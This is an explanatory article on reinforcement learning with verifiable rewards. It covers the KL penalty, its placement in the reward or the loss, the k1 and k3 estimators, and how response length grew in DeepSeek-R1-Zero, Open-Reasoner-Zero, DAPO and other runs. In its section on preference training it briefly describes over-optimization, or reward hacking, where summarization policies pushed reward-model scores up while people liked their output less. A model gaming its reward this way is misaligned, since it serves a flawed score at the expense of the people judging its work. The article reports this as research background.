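# Removing the KL penalty in verifiable-reward reasoning training and the growth of response length

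## Reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and where the KL penalty enters

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes a response, a rule or program scores the final answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. RLVR is part of post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLVR as the newest of these stages.

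Models in this kind of training often write increasingly long responses. Since early 2025, many developers have also dropped the KL penalty, a term in older recipes that holds the model close to a fixed earlier copy of itself. Keeping the penalty might also have kept responses closer to their earlier length. How much of the growth it could have prevented depends on exactly what the training objective rewards and penalizes.

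### A response as a series of choices

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the question and everything it has written so far. In reinforcement learning, the policy (written π) is the model viewed as this probability distribution. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes generation as starting from a question and stopping when the policy emits an end-of-sequence token or reaches its output limit in tokens. Training software truncates any response that reaches this limit. Response length is the number of tokens the model generates for one question, including its reasoning.

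The model controls the length of a response only through when it emits the stop token. Responses get longer when that token becomes less likely where the model used to emit it, or when the model picks up behaviors that delay it, such as rechecking an earlier step.

A verifiable reward is the score that a rule or program gives to the final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning models, describes a typical scheme. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the model's answer with a reference answer and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise (some other implementations give −1 for a wrong answer). For code, it runs the submitted program against test cases. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. Apart from a small set of formatting rules, the reward placed no constraint on the reasoning, so a lucky guess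 and a careful derivation scored the same if they ended in the same number.

R1-Zero-style training is named after the paper's first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It applies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards directly to a base model, which has only learned to continue text. It skips supervised fine-tuning, the usual intermediate stage in which a model imitates example answers.

### From one reward to thousands of token updates

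The reward arrives once, at the end, while the response may contain thousands of tokens, each of them a separate choice. Policy-gradient methods bridge the gap with a simple rule. They nudge up the probability of every token that belonged to a better-than-expected outcome, and nudge down the probability of every token that belonged to a worse one. In the notation of Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, the update direction is the average over tokens of

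∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Aₜ

where sₜ is the text so far, aₜ is the token chosen, and Aₜ is the advantage. The advantage measures how much better the response or token did than expected. Its sign decides whether the token becomes more or less likely, and its size decides by how much.

Subtracting an expected value from the reward keeps training from reinforcing correct answers to questions the model already solves every time. Another correct answer to such a question provides no new information, but a raw reward of 1 would still raise the probability of every token in the response. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) shows that the subtraction leaves the gradient correct on average and makes it much less noisy.

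Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), proposed by Schulman and colleagues, discourages large policy changes in each round of training. PPO may take several update steps on one batch of responses, and as the policy changes, the batch becomes less representative of what the policy would now write. For each token, PPO therefore computes the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that wrote the response. It clips the objective so that once this ratio has moved from 1 by more than a set fraction ε in the direction the advantage favors, moving it further brings no gain. With ε = 0.2, for example, there is no incentive to raise the probability of a token with a positive advantage from 0.10 to above 0.12 during that round. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues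 measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

PPO usually gets its expected value from a value model, a second network that learns to predict the final reward from a partial response. For language models, that network is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that the reward is also hard to predict for long reasoning, because the policy may later revise or contradict what it wrote earlier.

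Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without the value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method, sampled 64 responses to each question and took the group's own average reward as the expectation. The advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and every token in the response receives that same number. Take a group of four, two of them correct:

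| Response | Length (tokens) | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| B | 4,000 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| C | 600 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| D | 6,000 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. If only A had been correct, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and the others' about −0.58, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. If all four had been correct or all wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the group.

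The length column plays no part in any of these numbers. B is ten times as long as A and has the same advantage, and all 4,000 of its tokens share the credit, including any that went down a blind alley before the model recovered. (Length does come in at the next step, because the original GRPO formula divides each response's token terms by that response's length.)

### The KL penalty and the reference model

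The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a policy π and a reference model π_ref it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

summed over everything the policy might write. It is zero when the two agree exactly and positive otherwise. Suppose that at some point in a solution only two next tokens are possible, "So" and "Wait". The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy has moved to 0.5 and 0.5. The divergence at that point is 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 in natural-log units. The order of the two distributions matters. With the policy written first, as here, the divergence grows without bound as the policy puts weight on text that the reference model treats as nearly impossible.

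The reference model is a frozen earlier copy of the policy, usually the model as it stood when reinforcement learning began. The standard objective sets the reward against the distance from it:

maximize E[reward] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL coefficient β sets the penalty per unit of divergence from the reference model. At β = 0.1, a policy with a divergence of 5 units receives a penalty of 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer. Setting β = 0 removes the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. Some implementations subtract the term from the reward token by token, and others add it directly to the loss.

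In their survey, Wang and colleagues give the policy that maximizes this objective for any β above zero. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(reward/β), then rescales so that the total is 1. With rewards of 0 and 1, this raises the odds of a correct response against a wrong one by a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Two responses with equal rewards keep the relative odds that the reference model gave them. Real training runs stop well short of this optimum, but the penalty pulls them toward it. At β = 0 that pull disappears, and all policies that always answer correctly score equally under the objective.

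The KL penalty and PPO's clipping both limit how much the policy changes, but they measure the change from different starting points. Clipping compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch, which changes during training. It limits the size of each step but not the total change, so a few thousand small steps can take a model far from where it started. The KL penalty measures distance from a frozen reference model, and a developer can remove it without changing the clipping. Schulman and colleagues tried a KL penalty in place of clipping, and it scored lower, 0.74 at best. However, their penalty measured distance from the policy before the latest update, so the result is only weak evidence about penalizing distance from a frozen reference model.

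### Why preference training used the penalty

The KL penalty entered language-model training through work on human preferences, where no program can check the answer. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a text, trained a reward model to predict those picks, and then used PPO to train a language model to score well under that reward model. Such a reward model is only accurate near the text it was trained on. If the policy moves far enough, it starts to produce text unlike anything the labelers saw, where a high score may mean very little. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted β · log(π/π_ref) from the reward partly to keep the policy within the range where the reward model was valid. They also wanted the penalty to preserve some variety in the output and, in their style tasks, to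 keep the text coherent and on topic.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) tested this worry directly by training summarization policies with different values of β, so that some stayed close to the starting model and others moved far from it. People then compared the results with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, the reward model kept predicting gains while people liked the summaries less, until its scores were negatively correlated with human judgment. Later writers call this over-optimization, or reward hacking, and preventing it is still the usual reason given for the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains the β term in those words.

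A learned reward can also be biased toward longer text. When labelers improved a summary by making it shorter, the largest reward model that the summarization researchers tested in this way preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges. A program that compares a final number with a reference answer does not have this bias.

These early papers do not list length control among the purposes of the penalty, and the responses they dealt with were short. The style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues called for continuations of 24 tokens, and the summaries were meant to stay under 48. Any effect the penalty has on a response of 20,000 tokens is unintended.

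### The same reward at 500 tokens and at 50,000

Reinforcement learning often includes a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step before it arrives. With γ = 0.9999, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.95 at the first token of a 500-token response, and less than 0.01 at the first token of a 50,000-token response.

Language-model training commonly sets γ to 1, which turns off discounting. Both of the early preference papers did this, as did *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), which applied PPO to a base model with a rule-based reward. With γ = 1 and a single reward at the end, the return (the total reward still to come) at every token of a response equals the score of the final answer.

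A correct answer earns a reward of 1 whether it takes 500 tokens or 50,000, provided the output limit allows that many. The reward includes no penalty for the extra computation and no bonus for writing more. Length can still change indirectly. If a model's longer attempts at a question are right more often than its shorter ones, training will favor them because they are right, and average length will rise with accuracy.

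If training directly penalizes or rewards length, the effect must come from something other than the correctness reward. Possible sources are the KL term, the way the loss averages over tokens, a discount factor below 1, and an output limit that causes unfinished responses to be marked wrong.

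## How response length grew in DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its replications

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model that drew attention to growing responses, using GRPO with a KL penalty throughout. The penalty's coefficient was 0.001, and the average response still grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Other teams, some of which dropped the penalty, then tried to reproduce the result on smaller open models. Responses grew in many of those runs, but not all.

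### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek ran the experiment at two model sizes. The large run started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, and *DeepSeek-R1* lists the run's settings. The small run started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from Alibaba. That run's settings are in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the paper.

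| Setting | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| KL coefficient (β) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Reference reset | every 400 steps | every 400 steps |
| Questions per step | 32 | 32 |
| Responses per question | 16 | 16 |
| Output limit (tokens) | 32,768, then 65,536 from step 8,200 | 32,768 |

The large run lasted 10,400 steps, or 1.6 passes through the training questions. During the run, the model's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition whose whole-number answers are easy for a program to check. Accuracy reached 86.7% when DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per problem and took the most common one.

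DeepSeek plots the average length of responses to the training questions and describes a steady increase throughout training. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, tested the finished DeepSeek-R1-Zero on ARC-AGI-1, where it averaged about 11,000 tokens per task. DeepSeek-R1, which also had supervised fine-tuning, averaged about 6,000 and scored slightly higher, 15.8% against 14%. The puzzles differ from the training questions, so the 11,000 figure is only a rough estimate of the average response length at the end of training.

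The KL penalty in this run was weak. Its coefficient was 0.001, compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, so a divergence of 5 units would produce a penalty of only 0.005.

The reference resets weakened the penalty further. Each reset replaced the reference model with the latest policy, which brought the measured divergence back to zero. The penalty therefore applied only to movement since the last reset, not the total distance from DeepSeek-V3-Base. The run contained 26 stretches of 400 steps, so a twentyfold increase in length, spread evenly, needs growth of only about 12% per stretch.

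DeepSeek explains the resets as a compromise. Over thousands of steps, a policy that learns long reasoning can move far from its starting point, and the resets give it room to explore while keeping training stable. (DeepSeek also put the KL term in the loss, arguing that KL in the reward may hold length down.)

Responses grew in this run despite a small KL penalty and regular resets of the reference model. The run doesn't show what would have happened with a larger coefficient or a permanently fixed reference model. It is also unclear whether responses would have grown faster at β = 0, because DeepSeek reports no matching run without the penalty.

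### The jump at step 8,200

At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the output limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Response length and accuracy both jumped then, which DeepSeek attributes to the new limit. The KL coefficient did not change. Counted from the start of training, the nearest resets of the reference model fell at steps 8,000 and 8,400.

A higher limit can raise the average length in two ways. The first is immediate and requires no change in the policy. Suppose 5% of responses reach a limit of 32,768 tokens and would average 50,000 without it. Raising the limit enough for them to finish adds 0.05 × 17,232, or about 860 tokens, to the overall average.

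The second way is through the reward. A response that reaches the limit before giving its final answer gets no reward for correctness, however good its reasoning. In a group where other responses are correct, its advantage is negative. When the limit is doubled, some of these responses finish with a correct answer. Their advantage becomes positive, and training reinforces the long reasoning it had discouraged.

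Accuracy also rose with the output limit in other runs. In *UloRL*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, already a reasoning model, under four output limits and without a KL penalty. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 70.9% before this training to 73.5% with a limit of 32,000 tokens, 79.9% with 64,000, 81.6% with 96,000 and 82.8% with 128,000. They suggest the gain at 32,000 was small because the model was already strong at that length. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replication studies, describes a similar pattern within a single run. The developers of DeepScaleR raised the limit from 8,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 24,000, and performance improved at each stage.

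The jump followed a change that DeepSeek made to the training setup, so it does not fit the claim in *DeepSeek-R1* that thinking time grew "solely" through "intrinsic adaptation" rather than external changes. That claim may describe the first 8,200 steps, when the limit stayed the same.

Some of the reported accuracy gain may also have come during this late phase. The January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* gave a final AIME score of 71.0%, compared with 77.9% in the revised paper. According to *DeepSeek-R1 (Nature Version)*, a reader's blog notes on the revision, the January curves stopped at about step 8,500. If that is right, DeepSeek's first published results covered only about 300 steps under the higher limit, and the later ones covered 2,200. The notes are a weak source, and the two scores could differ for other reasons.

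### What filled the longer responses

DeepSeek looked for signs of the model checking its own work by counting ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". Three people drew up the list. The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

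These counts are hard to interpret because longer responses contain more of almost every word. If responses grew tenfold while the count grew sevenfold, the words became less frequent per thousand tokens. The pattern for "wait" is more informative because the model went from almost never using the word to using it often, which must reflect some change in how it writes. But the sharpest rise came close to when the output limit changed.

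Responses with self-reflection were not reliably more accurate. Liu and colleagues sampled eight responses to each question from the finished DeepSeek-R1-Zero and compared accuracy on the questions where at least one response contained self-reflection. On nearly half of these questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate than the others. This comparison covers only the finished model, and Liu and colleagues point out that reflection could still have helped during training by leading the model to try more approaches.

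### Open-Reasoner-Zero: growth without a KL penalty

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* left the KL penalty out of both the reward and the loss. Its developers, at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company StepFun, trained Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They used PPO and, unlike DeepSeek, gave no separate reward for formatting.

Reward and response length rose at all four model sizes. Length was least regular in the 32-billion-parameter model, where it fluctuated noticeably while reward kept climbing, so average length was a poor guide to step-to-step progress in that run.

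Although their responses grew longer, the small models still solved few competition problems. After training, the 0.5-billion-parameter model solved 1.0% of AIME 2024 problems and the 1.5-billion model 3.5%, compared with 17.9% at 7 billion and 48.1% at 32 billion. The two small models solved 31.0% and 58.0% of the easier MATH500 problems.

Around step 680, the curves for reward, average response length, and the average length of correct responses containing reflective phrases such as "wait," or "alternatively," all steepened. The developers compared responses from before and after that point and found more pronounced reflection in the later ones, but they had no explanation for the change. Unlike the jump in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it did not coincide with a reported change to the output limit.

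The 7-billion-parameter model showed similar sudden increases on test problems, most clearly on AIME 2024 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The shared timing suggests that length and accuracy were connected, but doesn't show how. The model may have become more accurate because it reasoned for longer, or a new way of solving problems may have raised accuracy and taken more tokens.

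The developers also found that correct responses with reflective phrases were longer than the average response throughout training. This is weaker evidence than it looks because a longer response has more chances to contain any given phrase, so selecting for the phrase also selects for length.

The developers also compared training sets of different sizes, starting from 7,500 questions, and the larger sets produced higher rewards and longer responses. Response length grew less in the versions they trained with a KL penalty.

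Training steps are not directly comparable across runs because the number of responses per step differs. Open-Reasoner-Zero used 8,192 responses for each policy update (64 for each of 128 questions), while DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 512. By step 680, Open-Reasoner-Zero had processed about 5.6 million responses, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1-Zero did in its entire run. Open-Reasoner-Zero also reports matching the AIME 2024 score of DeepSeek's Qwen-32B run (48.1% against 47.0%) in a tenth of the steps, but each of its steps used 16 times as many responses.

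### DAPO: growth with stalls and declines

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also started from Qwen2.5-32B and removed the KL penalty. Their algorithm, Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization, is a modified GRPO. It averages the loss over all tokens in a group of responses and skips questions whose sampled responses are all correct or all wrong. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

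In Yu and colleagues' run, AIME 2024 accuracy rose from near 0% to 50% in half as many policy updates as DeepSeek's Qwen-32B run used. Response length also rose overall, but it stalled or even fell for considerable periods, and Yu and colleagues point to similar stretches in DeepSeek's results. They do not treat a pause in growth as a failure in itself, and they watch length together with accuracy on held-out problems to judge whether a run is deteriorating.

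According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, response length in the DAPO run settled at around 5,000 tokens. The output limit was 20,480, with a length penalty that began at 16,384 and increased up to the limit. The average response was therefore well short of the penalty, although the average gives little indication of how many individual responses reached it. The survey also reports that length in Light-R1's training leveled off below the limit, at about 9,000 tokens out of 24,000.

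In *DAPO*, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model began to check and revise its reasoning during training. Yu and colleagues saw almost none of this behavior early on. In the example they print, the model stops partway through a geometry problem and reconsiders the angle between two planes.

### Runs where responses stayed level or got shorter

Response length does not always grow during training with verifiable rewards. *Beyond Markovian* (2025) tracked it in two mathematics models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On most benchmarks, length tended to fall under every algorithm tested. All three models already reflected and backtracked before reinforcement learning, often in ways that did little to improve accuracy. The paper attributes the shorter responses to training, which it says removed some of this redundant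 text.

The starting model made a similar difference in vision tasks. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports that when training started from a model that could already follow instructions, response length dropped sharply early on and then leveled off, while accuracy improved. Adding a direct reward for length made responses much longer but hardly changed benchmark accuracy.

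The wording of the prompt can determine whether responses lengthen or shorten during training. *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025) trained several models on a forecasting task. When the prompt encouraged extended deliberation, responses from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its responses) grew from about 900 tokens to between 1,400 and 1,600. They shrank from about 1,700 tokens to between 600 and 800 when the prompt favored brevity. This happened under both GRPO and DAPO. With a third prompt, most of the other models finished training with responses below 300 tokens.

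Length growth still varied widely between two runs from 2026. *IterSynth* (2026) trained a search agent that alternates between planning searches and summarizing its findings. The agent's average output per turn rose from about 1,425 tokens to between 1,560 and 1,580 by about step 45, then stayed flat while accuracy continued to improve. *Ring-Zero* (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model whose responses kept getting longer, and they were nearly twice as long under a 32,000-token limit as under a 16,000-token one.

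### The runs side by side

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer with the KL penalty in place, so removing the penalty was not necessary for growth. Removing it also does not appear to be sufficient, since most models in the transit study still ended with short responses even though DAPO in its published form has no KL term.

These runs cannot show how much the KL penalty slowed length growth in the runs that used it. The closest comparison is between DeepSeek's Qwen-32B run, with a KL coefficient of 0.001, and DAPO, with a coefficient of 0. They share a base model but also differ in their training questions, the score for a wrong answer, the clipping range, the treatment of overlong responses and how the loss averages over tokens. Any of these differences could affect length.

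Even for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it is unclear whether the training code divided each response's loss by its length. The original GRPO formula includes this division. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* averages over responses without it, but the code may have differed from the printed formula.

In the table, lengths are in tokens, "about" marks approximate values, and a dash marks a missing value.

| Run | Base or starting model | Algorithm | β | Loss normalization | Output limit | Length from start to end |
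|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | GRPO | 0.001, with resets | Average over responses; no length divisor in the formula | 32,768, then 65,536 | Hundreds to thousands |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | GRPO | 0.001, with resets | As above | 32,768 | – |
| *Open-Reasoner-Zero* | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 32B | PPO | 0 | Average over tokens in the formula | – | Rose at all four sizes |
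| *DAPO* | Qwen2.5-32B | Modified GRPO | 0 | Total tokens in the group | 20,480 | Rose unevenly to about 5,000 |
| Light-R1 | – | – | – | – | 24,000 | Settled at about 9,000 |
| *Beyond Markovian* | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B and 7B; distilled Llama 8B | Several | – | – | – | Fell on most benchmarks |
| Transit study, deliberative prompt | Model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | GRPO and DAPO | – | – | – | About 900 to about 1,400–1,600 |
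| Transit study, concise prompt | Model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | GRPO and DAPO | – | – | – | About 1,700 to about 600–800 |
| *Ring-Zero* | Trillion-parameter model | – | – | Token-level in the early stages | 16,000 or 32,000 | Kept growing; nearly twice as long at 32,000 |
| *IterSynth* | – | – | – | – | – | About 1,425 to about 1,560–1,580 per turn |

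## How a KL penalty can charge for length

A KL penalty can discourage long responses if the training code subtracts it from the reward. If the code adds it to the loss instead, as GRPO does, the same penalty with the same coefficient has almost no effect on length. Both placements subtract β times a divergence from the objective, but they differ in which of the policy's choices the penalty can influence.

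### KL in the reward

With KL in the reward, each token carries its own charge. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, write PPO's reward for token t as

r′ₜ = rₜ − β · log [π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ)]

With a verifiable reward, rₜ is zero for every token except the last, where it equals the answer's score. The KL penalty on a token is positive if the policy gives that token a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative, which makes it a small bonus, if the policy gives it a lower one. Averaged over the tokens the policy might write next, the penalty equals β times the KL divergence at that point, which is never negative.

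PPO maximizes the sum of these rewards, so the charges add up over the response:

return = score of the answer − β · (sum of the log-ratios of all its tokens)

Consider a model that has reached an answer and can either stop or go on to check it. Let p_stop be its chance of being right if it stops and p_go its chance if it continues. Let K be the total divergence it can expect to add by continuing. Going on gives a higher expected return only if

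p_go − p_stop > β · K

Extra text that doesn't change the chance of success therefore lowers the return, unless the policy's probabilities for that text exactly match the reference model's, which makes K zero. With no discounting (γ = 1), the return for choosing to continue includes the full penalty on every later token.

Suppose β = 0.001, the value DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, and the average divergence is 0.05 nats per token. (A nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural.) A 1,000-token response accumulates 50 nats, for a penalty of 0.05. A 10,000-token response accumulates 500 nats, for a penalty of 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer. Going from the shorter to the longer response increases the expected reward after the penalty only if it raises the chance of success by more than 45 percentage points. At β = 0.04, the penalty for even the 1,000-token response would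 be 2, twice the reward for a correct answer.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* also argues that PPO's approach penalizes the cumulative divergence, which "may implicitly penalize the length of the response" and so keep it from increasing. The inequality above supports this mechanism, but the size of the effect depends on β and on how much divergence the extra tokens add, so the "may" is justified. The paper's accompanying comparison of PPO and GRPO concerns their performance on mathematics problems and does not test the claim about length.

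### KL in the loss

GRPO leaves the reward alone and puts the KL term directly in the objective. In the usual per-token form, as Zhang and colleagues write it, GRPO maximizes the average over a group of G responses of

(1 / |oᵢ|) · Σₜ [clipped advantage termᵢₜ − β · KLᵢₜ]

where |oᵢ| is the length of response i in tokens. The sum grows with length, but the division cancels that growth and leaves an average per token. Under the same assumption of 0.05 nats per token, a response of 1,000 tokens costs 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, and so does a response of 10,000. (The divisor also applies to the advantage term, which has its own effect on length.)

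Removing the division would not turn this into a penalty on length. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) splits the gradient of the expected KL divergence into two parts. The first changes the policy's probabilities at the points in the text that it already reaches, and the second changes which points it reaches. KL in the reward supplies the second part, but KL in the loss supplies only the first because automatic differentiation cannot trace back through the random sampling of tokens.

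A penalty on length has to come from the second part. When a model writes "Wait" instead of stopping, perhaps a thousand more tokens follow, each with some divergence from the reference model. If KL is in the reward, the penalties on those tokens lower the return for writing "Wait", but if KL is in the loss, each token is pulled toward the reference model separately and its divergence has no effect on the earlier choice to continue. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) describes two mistakes in open-source projects and papers: differentiating a KL estimate as a loss, which does not generally give the intended gradient, and ignoring the sequential nature of text, which gives a partial gradient at best.

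What remains is a pull on each token's probability toward the reference model's, and this includes the stop token. It can restrain length a little. Imagine that the reference model would stop after a first answer with probability 0.3, while the policy now stops there with probability 0.1. For the estimator that GRPO uses, the average pull on the stop token's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) is

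β · (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.0002 at β = 0.001

The reward pushes on the same logit. If the average advantage of continuing exceeds that of stopping by d, the push against stopping is 0.1 × 0.9 × d, ignoring clipping. This push balances the KL penalty's pull at d = 0.0002 / 0.09, or about 0.002. In a group where half the responses are correct, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.5, so the balance point is an accuracy gain of about 0.1 percentage points. Any larger gain from continuing will push the stop probability down further. At β = 0.04, the balance point would be about 4.4 percentage points, which is no longer negligible. The length divisor scales both forces equally, so it does not affect the balance point.

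The penalty's pull toward the reference model also weakens once a check is under way. After the words "Wait, let me verify this", the reference model would keep writing too. Both models then give the stop token a low probability, so the penalty has little difference to correct.

*DeepSeek-R1* writes the objective over whole responses, with one probability ratio and one KL term per response and no length divisor. Taken literally, this KL term grows with length. A response whose log-ratios sum to 50 nats has a KL term of about 49, or 0.049 after multiplication by β. But the gradient of the term is the gradient of the response's log-probability multiplied by 1 − R, where R is the reference model's probability for the response divided by the policy's. For 50 nats, R is about 10⁻²², and for 500 nats it is even smaller, so the multiplier is practically 1 in both cases. A 1,000-token response and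 a 10,000-token response therefore receive the same downward push, and equal pushes on all sampled responses cancel on average. So even this version of the formula would not penalize length the way a KL penalty in the reward does.

### The k3 estimator and a missing weight

Training code usually estimates the divergence from the token that the policy actually wrote, without summing over the whole vocabulary. The simplest estimator, k1, is the log-ratio log(π/π_ref). GRPO uses another, k3. With r = π_ref/π for the sampled token, it is

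k3 = r − 1 − log r

Both give the right answer on average, as the earlier example with two possible next tokens shows:

| Sampled token | Reference probability | Policy probability | k1 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.59 | 0.21 |
| "Wait" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.81 |
| Average under the policy | | | 0.51 | 0.51 |

k3 is appealing because it is never negative and usually varies less from token to token. However, an estimator with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. Shah and colleagues worked through the four combinations of estimator and placement, assuming that the current policy generated the responses. Only k1 in the reward gives the gradient of the true divergence over whole responses. With k1 in the loss, the gradient is zero on average, so the penalty only adds noise. With k3 in the loss, the policy descends the forward KL divergence (the one with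 the reference model written first) separately at each point it reaches. This produces the simple pull of β · (0.3 − 0.1).

Shah and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with each combination. Putting k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β they tried. Training was stable with the two common choices, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss. For Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.05, accuracy was higher with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. The output limit in these runs was only 1,024 tokens, so they are weak evidence on whether k1 in the reward would limit long reasoning.

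GRPO's KL term has a further error when training reuses responses from an older policy. Zhang and colleagues point out that each k3 value should then be multiplied by the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. If a token's probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.20 since it was generated, its k3 value should count twice, but GRPO counts it once. R1-Zero's training reused responses this way. DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 batches, so the policy had already changed by the second batch. The missing weight distorts the KL term's effect on individual tokens, but correcting it would not make the term penalize length.

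### Measured divergence per token

The figure of 0.05 nats was an assumption. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base without a KL penalty (β = 0), using GRPO for 140 steps on 47,000 mathematics problems, and compared its token probabilities with those of the base model. The divergence was 0.084 on MATH-500 and 0.019 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The same base model, when trained to imitate another model's solutions, diverged much more, by 0.372 and 0.283 on the same tests.

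Treating the reinforcement-learning figures as averages per token gives these costs at β = 0.001:

| Divergence per token (nats) | In the reward, 1,000 tokens | In the reward, 10,000 tokens | Averaged in the loss, either length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (assumed) | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.00005 |
| 0.084 (mathematics) | 0.084 | 0.84 | 0.000084 |
| 0.019 (instructions) | 0.019 | 0.19 | 0.000019 |

On mathematics, a 10,000-token response would lose most of the reward for a correct answer. These figures are rough for a penalized run, because a penalty would have kept the divergence lower and training for much longer than 140 steps could have raised it.

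The divergence is also spread unevenly across tokens, which the average doesn't show. In one short algebra problem from Huan and colleagues, only 15 tokens of the RL-trained model's solution, including "Now", "define" and "add", had a different rank in the base model's predictions. In the imitation-trained model's much longer solution, 390 tokens did.

*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale. The team took responses to AIME 2024 problems from two reinforcement-learning versions of Qwen2.5-32B and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each version and the base model at every token. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions in the model trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and at more than 98% in the model from the SimpleRL project. Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric relative of KL that cannot exceed 0.69,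 so these results show where the change occurs but cannot be converted into a KL penalty in nats. The divergence was largest near the start of a response, shrank through the middle, and rose slightly toward the end, which the team links to answer formatting and to stopping.

The few changed tokens accounted for much of the improvement. When the team let the base model write but substituted the DAPO model's choices where the two diverged, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 8% to over 44%. The substitutions changed about 280 tokens per response, or 7.8% of the text.

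*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reached a similar result with the reverse setup, generating text with the base model and recording the trained model's top-ranked token at each position. The two models' top tokens rarely differed. Where they did, the base model was usually uncertain, and the trained model's top token ranked about second on average in the base model's predictions.

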